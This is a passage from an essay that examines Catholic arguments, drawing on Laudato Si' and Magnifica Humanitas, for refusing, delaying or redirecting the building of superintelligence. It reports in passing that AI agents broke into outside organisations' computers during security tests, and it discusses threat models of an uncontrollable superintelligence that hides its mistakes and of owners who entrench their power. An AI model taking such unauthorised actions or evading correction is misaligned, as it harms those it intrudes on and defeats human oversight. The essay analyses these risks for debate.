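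Olah's admission supports Leo's account of private power, and it carries some weight because it went against his company's interest. A sceptic might answer that it served Anthropic's interest, since a company can gain trust by confessing to temptation beside a pope. Anthropic (2026) published the speech on its own website and described Olah's visit as part of its initiative to widen the conversation about AI. The admission could have both hurt and helped the company. His claim about incentives is credible even without his testimony, because any company that has to raise money and keep ahead of its rivals faces them.

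Olah said that the world of technology needs "informed critics", according to the Catholic Times' *Anthropic's Christopher Olah urges global moral oversight of AI at Vatican presentation*. He ended by asking religious communities, scholars, governments and others to "push events in a better direction", a request that Catholic World Report's *Anthropic co-founder points to 3 ethical challenges of AI* also quotes. A critic who thinks that nobody should build superintelligence could be just as well informed, and would want more from Anthropic than a change of direction.

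Aleteia's *What did Anthropic cofounder say at the encyclical presentation?* (2026) adds that Olah separated the questions that belong to scientists from those that belong to religion and philosophy. This suits Leo, who claimed no technical answers. For superintelligence, the two are hard to separate because a decision to build or refuse it depends on both the scientific question of whether people could control it and the moral question of how much risk anyone may impose on people who never agreed to it. Most of the scientists best placed to judge whether people could control it work for the companies whose incentives Olah had just described, so the critics he asked for would need some way to check what those scientists tell them.

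## The argument that superintelligence is technocratic in its aim

An argument against superintelligence that depends on whether people could control it has to wait for what researchers find out. The argument from aim does not, because it locates the wrong in what superintelligence is for, and so it would apply to a perfectly safe system too. A supporter of permanent renunciation can set it out in four steps:

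1. A technology embodies the aims of the people who designed it.
2. The aim that defines superintelligence is to exceed human beings at every cognitive task, which makes capability an end in itself.
3. Good use cannot put right an artefact whose defining aim contradicts human dignity.
4. Therefore nobody should build superintelligence.

Francis and Leo XIV both teach a version of the first premise, and in paragraph 104 of *Magnifica Humanitas* Leo comes close to the third. Neither pope states the second. *Antiqua et Nova* describes superintelligence only as surpassing human intellectual capacities and does not say why anyone would want that, so an advocate of the argument has to add the claim about its aim. The list also omits a premise that the conclusion needs, that making capability an end in itself contradicts human dignity. Leo's warning against treating intelligence as absolute supports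 this premise, but he does not apply the warning to superintelligence.

Two Christian writers come close to making the argument. William Jones of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, wrote *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster* for Compact before Leo's encyclical came out. He traced the deeper questions about AI to "the aim of building superintelligence" rather than to the chatbots people already use, and he wanted the pope to denounce "the evil of the transhumanist vision". Joshua Treviño, an Orthodox Christian, goes further in *What the Vatican gets right, and wrong, about AI*, published in Engelsberg Ideas. He summarises more than a century of Catholic teaching as holding that all efforts "to supersede, overcome or replace man are both doomed and intrinsically evil".

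In Catholic moral theology, no intention or circumstance can justify an intrinsically evil act. If building superintelligence were such an act, the case against it would need no further argument. But "intrinsically evil" is Treviño's own summary, and he quotes no document that uses the phrase about AI. He also thinks it is a mistake to read *Magnifica Humanitas* as opposing AI as such. The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, makes a weaker statement in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). It writes that the tensions of human life cannot find a solution in any "substitution or suppression of the human". This rejects replacement as an answer to human weakness, but it does not classify building a machine as intrinsically evil. Although Leo approved the text's publication, it remains the work of advisers.

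### A fixed purpose or a tendency

The claim that a technology embodies its designers' aims can mean that those aims are permanently built in, so everyone who uses the technology serves them. It can also have the weaker meaning that the design makes some uses easier than others, but a determined user or a later engineer can work against it.

A thumbscrew has the fixed purpose of crushing thumbs, and someone who files it down into a paperweight no longer has a thumbscrew. The chips that companies use to train AI have no such fixed purpose. Engineers developed them to draw the pictures in video games, but a hospital that now uses them to read scans is not serving that original aim.

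The Vatican's wording mostly fits the milder meaning. Francis wrote that technical products condition how people live, which is weaker than saying they determine it. *Antiqua et Nova* likewise describes a tendency when it says that some developments "could also reinforce" relationships and power dynamics at odds with a proper understanding of the person.

A columnist for the National Catholic Reporter compares a flaw in an AI system's design to original sin, the damage that Catholics believe everyone inherits from the first human beings. He means that users cannot escape the bias of a badly designed system. But the Church teaches that original sin leaves people inclined towards evil without making them wholly corrupt, so a system with a flaw of that kind could still do good if people kept correcting it. The columnist asks for ethical guardrails in AI design and does not propose giving AI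 up.

An advocate of renunciation therefore needs more than the claim that technology is not neutral, which establishes only a tendency. He has to show that superintelligence, like the thumbscrew, has a fixed purpose that is part of what it is.

### What developers say it is for

"Aim" can refer to what a thing must be able to do or to why people want it. A crane must lift more than any person can, but nobody buys one in order to surpass human strength. The definition of superintelligence gives only the first kind of aim, since it sets a level of performance without specifying why people would want it.

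OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and, in the same sentence, gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The charter thus defines AGI by its ability to outperform the people it is meant to help. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that powerful AI would bring decades of medical progress within a few years. Jones uses the phrase "machines of loving grace" in Compact when he complains that the people steering AI claim their machines can save humanity "by usurping it".

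Taken at face value, these statements describe capability as a means. A means that exceeds human powers, such as a telescope, is not wrong for that reason alone. So the advocate must show either that developers want something other than what they say, or that a system better than people at everything is the wrong means to the ends they name.

AI developers' conduct is better evidence of what they want than their charters are. Francis thought the same about people who deny believing in the technocratic paradigm. Someone who puts up a tall building may want offices or may want the tallest building, and their response to a rival's plans can show which. In 1929 the builders of the Chrysler Building in New York secretly assembled a spire, which nobody could rent, and raised it to overtake a tower on Wall Street. An AI company does something similar if it changes its plans whenever a competitor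 scores higher on a test of ability, though no patient or customer needs the difference. One would have to look at each company separately, and its motive could change from year to year.

Whether superintelligence is justified as a means depends on why a system would have to surpass people at every task. Someone who wants to cure malaria needs a system that is very good at biology, but it doesn't also have to be better than people at winning elections or comforting the bereaved. If he insists that it must be, he should explain why.

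Developers do have a reason to build broad systems, even when the goal is a cure. Medical research draws on many abilities, such as reading papers, writing software and planning experiments, and engineers have had most success with models that learn many skills together from a very wide range of material. A useful medical system may therefore have to be broad. But this does not explain why it should outperform people at everything, or why a company would sell all of its abilities instead of restricting those that the cure does not require.

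OpenAI's measure of success is also open to a Catholic objection. *The Pope Against Technocracy*, in Crisis Magazine, stresses that Catholic teaching never treats labour merely as a way to earn an income, and quotes Leo's statement that work should not be seen "simply as a problem to be dealt with". Judging a machine by how much paid work it could take over leaves out most of what Leo values in work. But a machine's ability to do a job does not decide who will do it. A school could own software that teaches arithmetic better than its staff and still keep the teachers, because it wants children to learn from adults who know them.

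The second premise is therefore true of some possible builders and unproven of others. A team that wants superintelligence because it would be the most intelligent thing in existence has made capability an end in itself, but a team that wants it in order to cure diseases is treating capability as a means, even if it is mistaken in believing that it needs such a system.

### Whether greater ability contradicts human dignity

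Even if a company does want capability for its own sake, the advocate still has to show that this contradicts human dignity. The obvious place to look for support is paragraph 104 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where Leo writes that a system is "not merely a tool 'to be used well'" if its design or use "treats some lives as less worthy" or shuts people out without any possibility of appeal.

Hiring software that has learned to prefer men comes close to this, so Leo agrees with the advocate that good use cannot fix every system. But its makers could retrain it on fairer decisions. Leo asks people to examine how a system was designed and what view of the person its data contain, so he evidently thinks they can act on what they find. To justify permanent renunciation, the advocate needs to identify a defect that no redesign could remove.

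The definition of superintelligence does not require it to rank people or treat some lives as less worthy. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than everyone without affecting anyone's standing. An advocate might reply that a machine better than everyone at everything would be different, because people would come to feel second-rate and employers would treat them that way. This could well happen, but they would be valuing people by their performance, the mistake that the two dicasteries warn against.

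The argument has a serious problem here. Francis and Leo deny that a person's worth depends on capability, so on their view the mere existence of a more capable machine doesn't diminish anyone's dignity. Anyone who thinks being outperformed demeans human beings has accepted the measure of worth that the two popes reject.

Christian belief about angels also counts against the argument from aim. Thomas Aquinas taught that angels understand more perfectly than human beings do, and the International Theological Commission opens with the psalm that places people "a little lower than the angels" and says that God crowned them with glory and honour. So Christians have believed for centuries in creatures with greater minds without thinking any less of human beings. Treviño complains in Engelsberg Ideas that the Vatican's documents on AI leave out the nonhuman intelligences Christians have always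 acknowledged, but he wants them included for a different reason. He expects a machine to make a plausible claim to consciousness one day, and fears that people who base rights on aptitude will have no answer to it.

The advocate can answer that God made the angels, while engineers who set out to make a superior intelligence are taking God's place. That may be a sound religious objection, but the fault is now the builders' pride rather than the machine's ability. It has the same weakness as the objection about idolatry, because engineers who made no such claim for themselves could build the same machine.

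Leo's phrase about appeal is harder to dismiss. If a machine's judgment were far better than any official's, someone who lost a benefit or a job because of its decision might find nobody competent to hear the complaint. The wrong would then come from giving the machine the last word, which the definition of superintelligence does not require.

### Two readings of paragraph 126

Paragraph 126 of *Magnifica Humanitas* contains the sentence that seems to help the advocate most: "Humanity—in all its grandeur and woundedness—must never be replaced or surpassed." If "surpassed" means surpassed in ability, Leo has forbidden superintelligence without naming it. But the word could also mean surpassed in worth. Leo would then be forbidding people to treat humanity as a stage on the way to something better, without limiting how well a machine may perform.

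The first reading cannot be right in its simplest form, because Leo grants in paragraph 99 that machines surpass human beings in speed. The two dicasteries had already written that AI can produce text and images with a skill that often "rivals or surpasses" that of people, and that in fields such as medical diagnosis it can "supersede" human abilities. Neither they nor Leo expressed outrage at this. A more careful reader could say that Leo accepts machines that surpass people at some things but rejects a machine that surpasses them at everything. This reading has some merit, since nobody concludes that a car has surpassed humanity because it is faster than a runner, but people might well say so of a machine that beat them at everything.

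The context favours reading the sentence as a claim about worth. CommBox's summary of the text, *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, places it in Leo's argument against pursuing innovation to eliminate human limitations. He had written in paragraph 118 that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them". In paragraph 126 he later identifies the essence of humanity as the "capacity for relationship and love", and scoring higher in mathematics does not bring a machine closer to surpassing people in that capacity.

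Several readers understand Leo's view of the person in the same way. Su (2026), in *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, lists embodiment, relationships, feeling and conscience as what makes people human in his account, and observes that nobody can have these traits without being vulnerable. An invulnerable machine would therefore have less of them than a person, however intelligent it was. Persuasion's *What the Pope Is Telling Us* says the encyclical contrasts a vision in which dignity does not depend on intelligence or usefulness with one in which engineers measure and upgrade human beings, who are "eventually surpassed" as a lower stage of evolution. Commonweal had earlier read *Antiqua et Nova* as tempering both hopes and fears about AGI by insisting that human and machine intelligence are vastly different. This suggests that a machine could outperform people at every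 skill without becoming a better version of a human being.

Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the head of the Vatican's doctrinal department, also gave a clue when he helped to present the encyclical. The Catholic Herald (2026) reported that he criticised transhumanism and posthumanism, and complained that some forms of them propose "that humanity should be replaced". He was not explaining paragraph 126, but he spoke of replacement as something that certain thinkers advocate, not as a level of performance that a machine might reach.

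On this reading, Leo forbids people to act as if something had surpassed humanity. This seems to make his sentence pointless, because nothing can surpass human worth if it is inalienable. But people talk about rights in the same way. A prisoner cannot lose the right not to be tortured, and it still makes sense to say that nobody may violate it, because guards can act as if he had no such right.

Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* provides some further evidence. Its writer wanted firm words about the road to AGI and found the language of *Magnifica Humanitas* "soft in comparison" with what a Vatican adviser had said about superintelligence. He might have been less disappointed if he had read paragraph 126 as a ban. This is weak evidence, since critics can overlook a sentence in a long document.

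On the reading about worth, which is better supported, Leo still forbids a laboratory to set out to create humanity's successor in the hope that people will step aside for it. Better safety research would not make that aim acceptable. The International Theological Commission writes that present development swings between concrete improvements in people's lives and "dreams even of replacing humanity", and a single laboratory could employ people with either aim.

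### A protein program and a general system

AlphaFold, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical parts. Biologists often needed months or years of experiments to establish one such shape, and nobody can work it out unaided, so the program exceeds every human at a cognitive task. It has also helped researchers study diseases and look for drugs, and any argument that condemned it would be mistaken.

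The argument from aim doesn't condemn AlphaFold, because DeepMind's engineers could describe its task, predicting the shapes of proteins, without mentioning human ability. If biologists became twice as clever, the task would stay the same. Superintelligence, however, is defined as surpassing human ability, so its builders would have to aim higher if people became twice as clever. Someone who sets out to build superintelligence under that definition at least makes it look as though the point is to outdo people.

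However, companies with different aims can build the same machine. A company might start with a program like AlphaFold and teach it to design drugs, then to run the laboratory's robots, then to write up the results, raise money for trials and persuade regulators. Each addition has a medical purpose, and nobody on the staff uses the word "superintelligence". After ten years the system outperforms people at almost everything. If the wrong lies in the aim, this company has done nothing wrong, but a rival that built an identical system to beat humanity has. Yet the two systems would be indistinguishable to the people living with them, and an opponent of superintelligence presumably wants neither.

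The advocate may reply that at some point the company stopped needing its scientists and carried on anyway, and that by then its aim had become to do without people, whatever it said publicly. Purposes often change this way, and the rule in *Antiqua et Nova* that AI should assist human judgment and not replace it would count against the company. But the company could follow the rule without dismantling the system, by keeping its scientists and letting them decide what to investigate.

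### From condemning a project to condemning a machine

In Compact, Jones offers human cloning as a precedent. He recalls that the Church was among the institutions that judged cloning unacceptable early on. He credits Vatican documents, campaigns, national laws and non-binding international statements with creating a taboo that has largely restrained governments and scientists for twenty years. If he is right, societies can refuse a technology that some people are able and willing to develop.

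The cloning precedent is less helpful on the reasons for refusing superintelligence. The Church would reject cloning a child even if the procedure were safe, because it holds that making a child to a chosen genetic pattern wrongs the child. Training a model wrongs nobody in this way unless the model itself is someone, which the Vatican denies.

Jones cites Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advised Francis on AI, as saying that people must not proceed, but Benanti's objection leads to a conditional prohibition. In Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he calls the prospect of building uncontrollable systems "morally unacceptable" and objects to developing superintelligence without sufficient oversight. He asks for a broad scientific consensus that advanced AI can be safe and controllable, together with clear public consent. Neither could make superintelligence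 acceptable if the aim itself were wrong, just as a consensus that cloning was safe would not change the Church's mind about it.

The argument from aim shows that nobody should build superintelligence to replace human beings or because surpassing them seems worthwhile in itself. Safety research cannot overturn that conclusion, and an engineer who discovers that her employer has either aim has a reason to leave. But the conclusion doesn't apply to every machine that would count as superintelligent, because a machine's ability is not in itself an insult to anyone, and somebody might build one for a decent reason.

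An advocate could close the gap by arguing that no humane purpose requires a system that exceeds people at everything, so anyone who insists on building one must want something else. This is the most promising response because developers would have to justify the breadth of the system as well as its usefulness. It would work if narrower programs could find the same cures and supply the same energy, but that is a claim about medicine and engineering that new results could overturn. A Catholic who relied on it would be making a prudential judgment and could no longer promise to refuse superintelligence unconditionally.

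## The argument from irreversible harm and unaccountable power

Refusal can also rest openly on present circumstances. Someone who argues this way may grant that superintelligence could have a decent purpose, but she objects that nobody can now show it would be safe, that a failure could do serious, irreversible harm, and that the few people controlling it would answer to almost no one. She concludes that nobody should build it while this remains true. Her moral premises come from *Laudato Si'* and *Magnifica Humanitas*, though neither pope draws her conclusion there. Her factual premises are about AI research and the AI industry, so new evidence could overturn them.

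### What developers owe before they begin

In paragraph 183 of *Laudato Si'*, Francis argues that the study of a project's effects should begin with the planning, draw on several disciplines, and be free of economic and political pressure. It should cover working conditions, health, the local economy and public safety. Local residents should have a special place in the discussion and stay involved once the project is running. By this standard, an AI company that tests a finished model just before release has started too late. Its testing is also under economic pressure, because the company has already spent the money to build the model and employs many of the testers.

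Francis also asks people to compare the risks and benefits of the alternatives (paragraph 184). A company that compares superintelligence only with doing nothing has skipped this step, because it could also build programs that design drugs and do little else.

In paragraph 186, Francis takes the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. The declaration says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. Francis goes further. If objective information suggests that a project may cause serious and irreversible damage, he wants it halted or modified, even without indisputable proof. Its promoters then have to show conclusively that it will not cause serious harm.

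Francis reverses the burden of proof because the people most at risk are often the least able to collect evidence. A company proposing a mine can pay for years of water tests that families downstream cannot afford. The imbalance is greater in AI because the company holds the model, its training records and the computers a researcher would need to study it.

Paragraph 186 is about the environment, although Francis includes harm to the people who live in it. Applying it to superintelligence therefore requires a small inference.

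The principle also needs evidence of a threat, since anyone can imagine a disaster. Some appeared in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken into outside organisations' computers during security tests. O Dia's *'Máquinas são ferramentas, não pessoas', diz papa Leão XIV* (2026) names unauthorised actions by AI systems as one reason the debate about risk had intensified. The incidents show that leading developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits, and Francis asks for roughly such a guarantee. They do not show that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. The agents were not superintelligent, and in Anthropic's case people had set up the tests badly.

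### Nine questions for a superintelligence project

Francis asks nine questions in paragraph 185. Suppose a company tells a public hearing that it intends to train a superintelligence within three years.

The first question at the hearing is what the project will accomplish. The company can describe its hopes, such as cures and cheap energy, but it cannot say in advance what the finished system will do.

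The company can say why it wants the system, but its real reason may be that a rival will otherwise build it first. Leo XIV discussed this motive in a speech to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who attended, quotes the speech in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). Leo said that people who see AI merely as a race may think only of the finish line and forget those who are left behind. For him, the decisive question was what purpose AI should serve.

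The questions of where and when are easier to answer, because the company can name the sites of its data centres and the date training will begin. But these answers are less useful than they would be for a mine. A superintelligence would affect people everywhere, so everyone on earth counts as a local resident, and no one can predict the day a model will become more capable than its makers.

Engineers can explain how they train an AI system, but they cannot yet say with confidence how they would correct one that outperformed them at everything, including hiding its mistakes.

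The company will probably say that the project is for all humanity. Those conducting the hearing should ask what would hold it to that. For example, the company could sign a binding contract to sell any medicines at cost or to share its profits. Any developer could answer this question properly today, because drafting a contract doesn't require a scientific discovery.

Developers cannot measure the risks they name. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke at the same Vatican meeting as Leo. *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian report by 24 Chasa, says he told the meeting that the leading developers themselves admit that everyone on earth would very probably die if they succeeded. Some developers are less pessimistic than this, and their public estimates differ widely. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, helped to organise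 the meeting, so the speakers were not a neutral sample. But nobody has a record of earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a better figure. A company that admitted even a one per cent chance of killing everyone would be admitting the kind of threat that paragraph 186 describes.

The last two questions are what the costs are, and who will pay them and how. The company can estimate what its investors will pay for chips, buildings and electricity. It can only guess at the harm that job losses would do to workers, or that a disaster would do to everyone. Francis writes that using shared environmental resources is ethical only if those who incur the costs bear them in full, rather than leaving them to other peoples or future generations (paragraph 195). A company can insure itself against a factory fire, but if its system killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate.

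Francis says that some questions about a project matter more than others, though he does not say how many need good answers. He gives the example of water. People's other rights depend on having it, so he lets the right to water override every other consideration in an environmental assessment. An opponent of superintelligence can make the same argument about survival, and conclude that good answers about sites, dates and budgets cannot make up for having no answer about how to control a superintelligence.

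The nine questions are most important where nobody would get a second attempt. A developer could point out that the inventors of electric lighting couldn't have answered all of them either, but sellers of dangerous lamps could learn from the first fires and withdraw the lamps from sale.

### Power that people could not take back

Leo's worry about private power (*Magnifica Humanitas*, paragraphs 5, 95 and 108) applies even to a superintelligence that obeys its owners. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, raised the same worry at the United Nations in September 2026. He said that control of these tools "must not remain in the hands of a select few", according to IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026).

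Private power is not usually a reason to forbid a technology. The United States government broke up Standard Oil in 1911 without banning oil. People can often undo a concentration of power because the powerful still depend on them. A company needs staff who might strike and customers who might leave, and it has to obey officials who might prosecute it. But a superintelligence could do the staff's work, anticipate what officials would do and persuade the voters who elect them, so its owners might keep their power for as long as they liked.

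This forecast could be wrong, for instance if several rival systems kept one another in check. If it is right, an obedient superintelligence could do harm as irreversible as a disobedient one could, and the precautionary principle applies to both.

The principle of subsidiarity bears on who may take such a risk, and Leo applies it to technology companies in paragraphs 71 and 72. Francis had written in paragraph 196 of *Laudato Si'* that subsidiarity gives every level of society the freedom to develop its abilities and demands more responsibility for the common good from those who have more power. He added that some economic sectors now have more power than states.

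A decision to build a superintelligence would affect everyone, so the lowest level that could properly make it is presumably an international public body. A company's board answers to shareholders, and even if it decided wisely, it would be deciding for billions of people who had never given it that authority.

The board might reply that subsidiarity protects companies like its own from the state, and popes have used the principle to defend families, unions and businesses against governments that wanted to run everything. But a company whose system made the important judgments for schools, courts and farms would itself be the large body taking over the work of small ones.

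Under subsidiarity, a legitimate international body might one day approve building superintelligence. Francis wanted stronger international institutions, with officials who are fairly appointed by governments and have the power to impose sanctions (paragraph 175). No international body has such power over AI. Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* reports that in October Leo called the lack of effective institutions the "most urgent" problem. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about both the development and the use of AI. Until someone can challenge such decisions effectively, opponents have a reason to say that no company should decide to build superintelligence.

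### Decisions that machines must not take

In paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo rules out entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to machines. This rule seems to suit the argument well, and "otherwise irreversible" is broad, but he is writing about war. *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (OSV News, 2026) reports that when he presented the encyclical in May, he said he had heard very troubling accounts of increasingly autonomous weapons practically beyond anyone's ability to govern. A commander who lets software choose whom to kill breaks the rule, but Leo did not say there that an engineer who trains a general-purpose model also breaks it.

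In October the pope applied the rule beyond the battlefield, although only in a speech. Marcus quotes him as citing paragraphs 198 to 200 when he said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under human oversight. One of his examples, a person whose name is entered in a border control database, need not involve war.

Even in this wider form, the rule concerns handing decisions over to machines, so it does not directly cover the human decision whether to build a superintelligence. An opponent of building one has to add that it might take irreversible decisions that nobody had entrusted to it. Someone who leaves a loaded gun within a child's reach has not told the child to shoot, but most people would still hold him responsible if the child fired it. They would not blame him in the same way if he had locked the gun in a cabinet, so the comparison supports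 refusal only while developers have no reliable way to keep the system within limits.

### The people who die while others wait

Precaution can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligence might find treatments that would save many of them. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because acting and failing to act both carry risks and the principle forbids both. Francis avoids most of this problem by asking for a comparison of alternatives, but that comparison has to include the people who would die during the delay.

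As a rough calculation, suppose very generously that a superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, so that each year of delay means 60 million deaths. About 8 billion people are alive, so each percentage point of risk that the system kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay therefore reduces expected deaths overall if it lowers that risk by more than three quarters of a percentage point. Most people who take the danger seriously would expect a year of good safety research to achieve that, but a year in which nobody learned anything would not lower the risk.

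A permanent ban does worse on the same assumptions. If the risk is 10 per cent and never falls, refusing to build the system prevents 800 million expected deaths, but the deaths from waiting would exceed that number after about thirteen years.

Opponents can answer that no machine would end all death, and that narrower programs could find many of the same treatments. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and Francis considers solidarity with them a basic question of justice (paragraph 159). Finally, it gives a death from illness the same weight as a death from a risk that somebody else chose to take. A company that endangers people without their consent wrongs them in a way that it does not wrong a patient whose cure it has not yet found.

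The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a more limited version of precaution in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), which helps answer Sunstein. Drawing on John Rawls, he argued that it is reasonable to concentrate on avoiding the worst outcome when people have no reliable probabilities, face a possible outcome they cannot accept, and care relatively little about gains beyond what a safer option already gives them. Superintelligence plausibly meets the first two conditions. The third is false for someone dying of a disease that only a superintelligence could cure in time. It is much closer to true if a narrower program would find the cure a few years later.

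The objection therefore does not refute the case for a ban under present conditions, but supporters of the ban have to take the deaths seriously. They have a strong reason to fund narrower medical research, and they should care how long the ban lasts.

### The race

Refusal might also leave the work to people with fewer scruples. Suppose the two most careful of five AI companies stop work. The other three hire their engineers and carry on, and the world gets the same system a little later from less careful people. Governments can reason the same way about each other. IBTimes UK reports that Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and argued that the United States must keep its lead over China.

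Leo attacks "false realism" in paragraph 205 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he is again writing about war. Extending the phrase to AI companies is fair to the extent that both cases involve the same reasoning. People who believe a conflict is inevitable prepare for it, and their preparations alarm the other side, which then prepares too. In October Leo said that the future of AI is not predetermined. That day Marcus agreed with another speaker that people were mistaking the present path for the only possible one.

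Even if the race to superintelligence is avoidable, no single company may be able to end it. The argument from irreversible harm depends on consequences, so it would not require a company to withdraw if doing so made a catastrophe more likely. The argument from aim would still require withdrawal, since a person may not do wrong merely because someone else would otherwise do it. Companies should be slow to excuse themselves by claiming that their withdrawal would increase the risk, because each can easily believe that it is the careful one.

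Supporters of refusal can answer most of this objection by asking for a prohibition that binds everyone. Francis thought that individual countries could not solve the deeper environmental problems alone (paragraph 164), and he called for enforceable international agreements (paragraph 173). Leo has asked for a joint ban of this kind on one use of AI, lethal autonomous weapons. Marcus quotes him encouraging the states due to meet in Geneva in November 2026 to take concrete steps towards it.

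Francis also knew that such agreements often fail. He blamed the poor results of the 1992 Earth Summit on a lack of oversight, periodic review and penalties (paragraph 167). He counted the convention on trade in endangered species among the good examples, noting that it includes on-site visits (paragraph 168). A ban on superintelligence would probably need inspectors at large data centres, and governments that guard their technical secrets would have to let them in. If those governments refused, the ban might fail, and careful countries might lose influence without making anyone safer.

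The race objection also assumes that the winner would gain something. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first is no better off than its rival, and both governments have a selfish reason to stop. But they would have to believe in the danger, because a president who thinks the warnings are a hoax will still want to win. In September, Leo told reporters on the papal plane that experts' concerns about AI were not "fake news", according to IBTimes UK.

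### Conditions that developers might meet

Developers might one day produce the conclusive demonstration that Francis asks for. He also wants people to reassess a project when significant new information comes to light (paragraph 187), and evidence of safety would qualify. Leo's October speech also leaves this possibility open. As Marcus quotes him, he valued a reliable system that serves people above an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control, but he did not discuss a system that was both powerful and reliable.

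The argument from circumstances therefore supports prohibiting superintelligence until two conditions are met. There must be strong evidence that people can control the system, and those who control it must answer to the people it affects. Both conditions are necessary. If researchers proved that a superintelligence would obey its owners perfectly, but the owners were four company directors, the ban should stay in place. It should also stay if an elected world assembly took over the project but nobody knew how to control the result.

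Developers may find the first condition very hard to meet, because nobody can test a superintelligence without building one, and a weaker model's good behaviour does not prove that a stronger one will behave well. Francis can hardly have meant "conclusive" to require proof beyond all possible doubt. No developer could provide that, so the ban would be permanent in practice, and he says in paragraph 187 that he is not against every innovation that could improve people's lives. It is more sensible to demand stronger evidence the more people a failure could kill, which would still set a very high standard for superintelligence.

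Supporters of the prohibition would need another premise to justify making it permanent. They might try to prove that nobody could ever control a system more capable than its makers. The failures of 2026 would not be enough, because the proof would have to cover every possible design, including those nobody has thought of. Or they might claim that no human institution could ever hold so much power accountably. Christians who believe in original sin may be drawn to this claim, but people have often restrained powerful institutions with courts, elections and rival centres of power. Supporters would need to explain why none of these could ever restrain the owners of a superintelligence.

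A third, political premise is that companies under a conditional ban would keep preparing for the day it ended and would press the inspectors to bring that day forward. A permanent ban might therefore be safer than a conditional one, even if superintelligence could in principle become acceptable. A parliament could pass a permanent ban for that reason alone, but a later parliament that trusted its inspectors would have no moral reason to keep it.

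## The argument that superintelligence should be redirected

A person can share both popes' worries about AI and still think a ban would address the wrong problem. If greed, rivalry and private power cause the trouble, people should change who builds superintelligence, why they build it and who benefits. They would then have no reason left to refuse it.

### The theological case for technology

Christians believe that God made human beings in his image, and inventing things can be part of that likeness. Bishop Paul Tighe, a senior official in the Vatican's culture department, told the ethicist Brian Patrick Green in an interview that the image of God includes people's capacity to innovate and to improve the world for others (Green, 2022, *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*). In paragraph 111 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV treats technology as a good that comes from human creativity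 and can share in God's own creative act. Francis had earlier told a group of technologists and churchmen much the same, and said of AI's potential to help humanity that "we cannot dismiss it" (Francis, 2023, *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*).

A defender of redirection could also cite Jesus's parable of the talents, in which a master condemns a servant who buried the master's money because he was afraid of losing it. If intelligence is a gift, refusing to develop what it makes possible might be a similar failure.

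The defender next draws on paragraph 117, where Leo faults the vision behind transhumanism and posthumanism, not technology as such. Suppose a laboratory works on superintelligence because its founders want to leave the human body behind. The defender would say that if people who only want to cure diseases replaced the founders, the laboratory's computers and methods would be no more objectionable than any others.

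The Latin maxim *abusus non tollit usum* holds that the abuse of a thing does not rule out its right use. Forgers use printing presses, for example, but that is not a reason to close newspapers, because people already know what honest printing is. The maxim cannot show that a right use exists, which is why nobody uses it to defend nerve gas.

The last premise is that the goods of innovation are owed to everyone. Catholic teaching holds that God meant the goods of the earth for all people, and in paragraph 93 of *Laudato Si'* Francis subordinates private property to that purpose. If a superintelligence could design a cheap malaria vaccine that works for life, poor families would have a claim to it, and rich countries that banned the research for their own peace of mind would be keeping it from them. This is probably the defender's strongest point, because it uses the popes' own concern for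 the poor to argue against refusal. But a right to share in the benefits of innovation does not oblige anyone to develop a particular technology, least of all one that might damage the goods people already share.

Together, the premises create a presumption in favour of developing a technology. Suzanne Mulligan reads Leo's encyclical in this spirit, as neither defensive nor anti-technology, in *Institute faculty and staff reflect on Pope Leo’s first encyclical, Magnifica humanitas*, from Notre Dame's Institute for Social Concerns. But the presumption can be overturned. Francis told the same audience that people would realise AI's potential only if its developers consistently acted ethically, and that new technologies are sound "to the extent that they help respect" human dignity.

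### The Church's record of fostering technology

Green (2017), in *The Catholic Church and Technological Progress*, adds an argument from history. In Genesis, Adam and Eve sew themselves clothes from leaves, and God gives them better ones made of skins, which Green interprets as a gift of higher technology. Benedictine monks drained swamps and built reservoirs and mills, and archaeologists found the earliest known tidal mill at a monastery in Ireland. Carthusians drilled Europe's first artesian well in 1126. A French brotherhood devoted itself to building bridges, including the one at Avignon. In the 1120s Hugh of St Victor, who taught at a monastery in Paris, held that the mechanical arts have a part in human salvation.

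The Church has refused fewer technologies. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council banned the use of the crossbow against fellow Christians, without effect. The day after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Vatican condemned the atomic bomb and wished that its makers had destroyed it before anyone used it. The Church also rejects the contraceptive pill and in vitro fertilisation. Green regards these as exceptions and concludes that the Church is "anti-bad-technology" rather than against technology in general. He judges a technology by whether it helps people do good or evil, and thinks that most new technologies have been presumed innocent.

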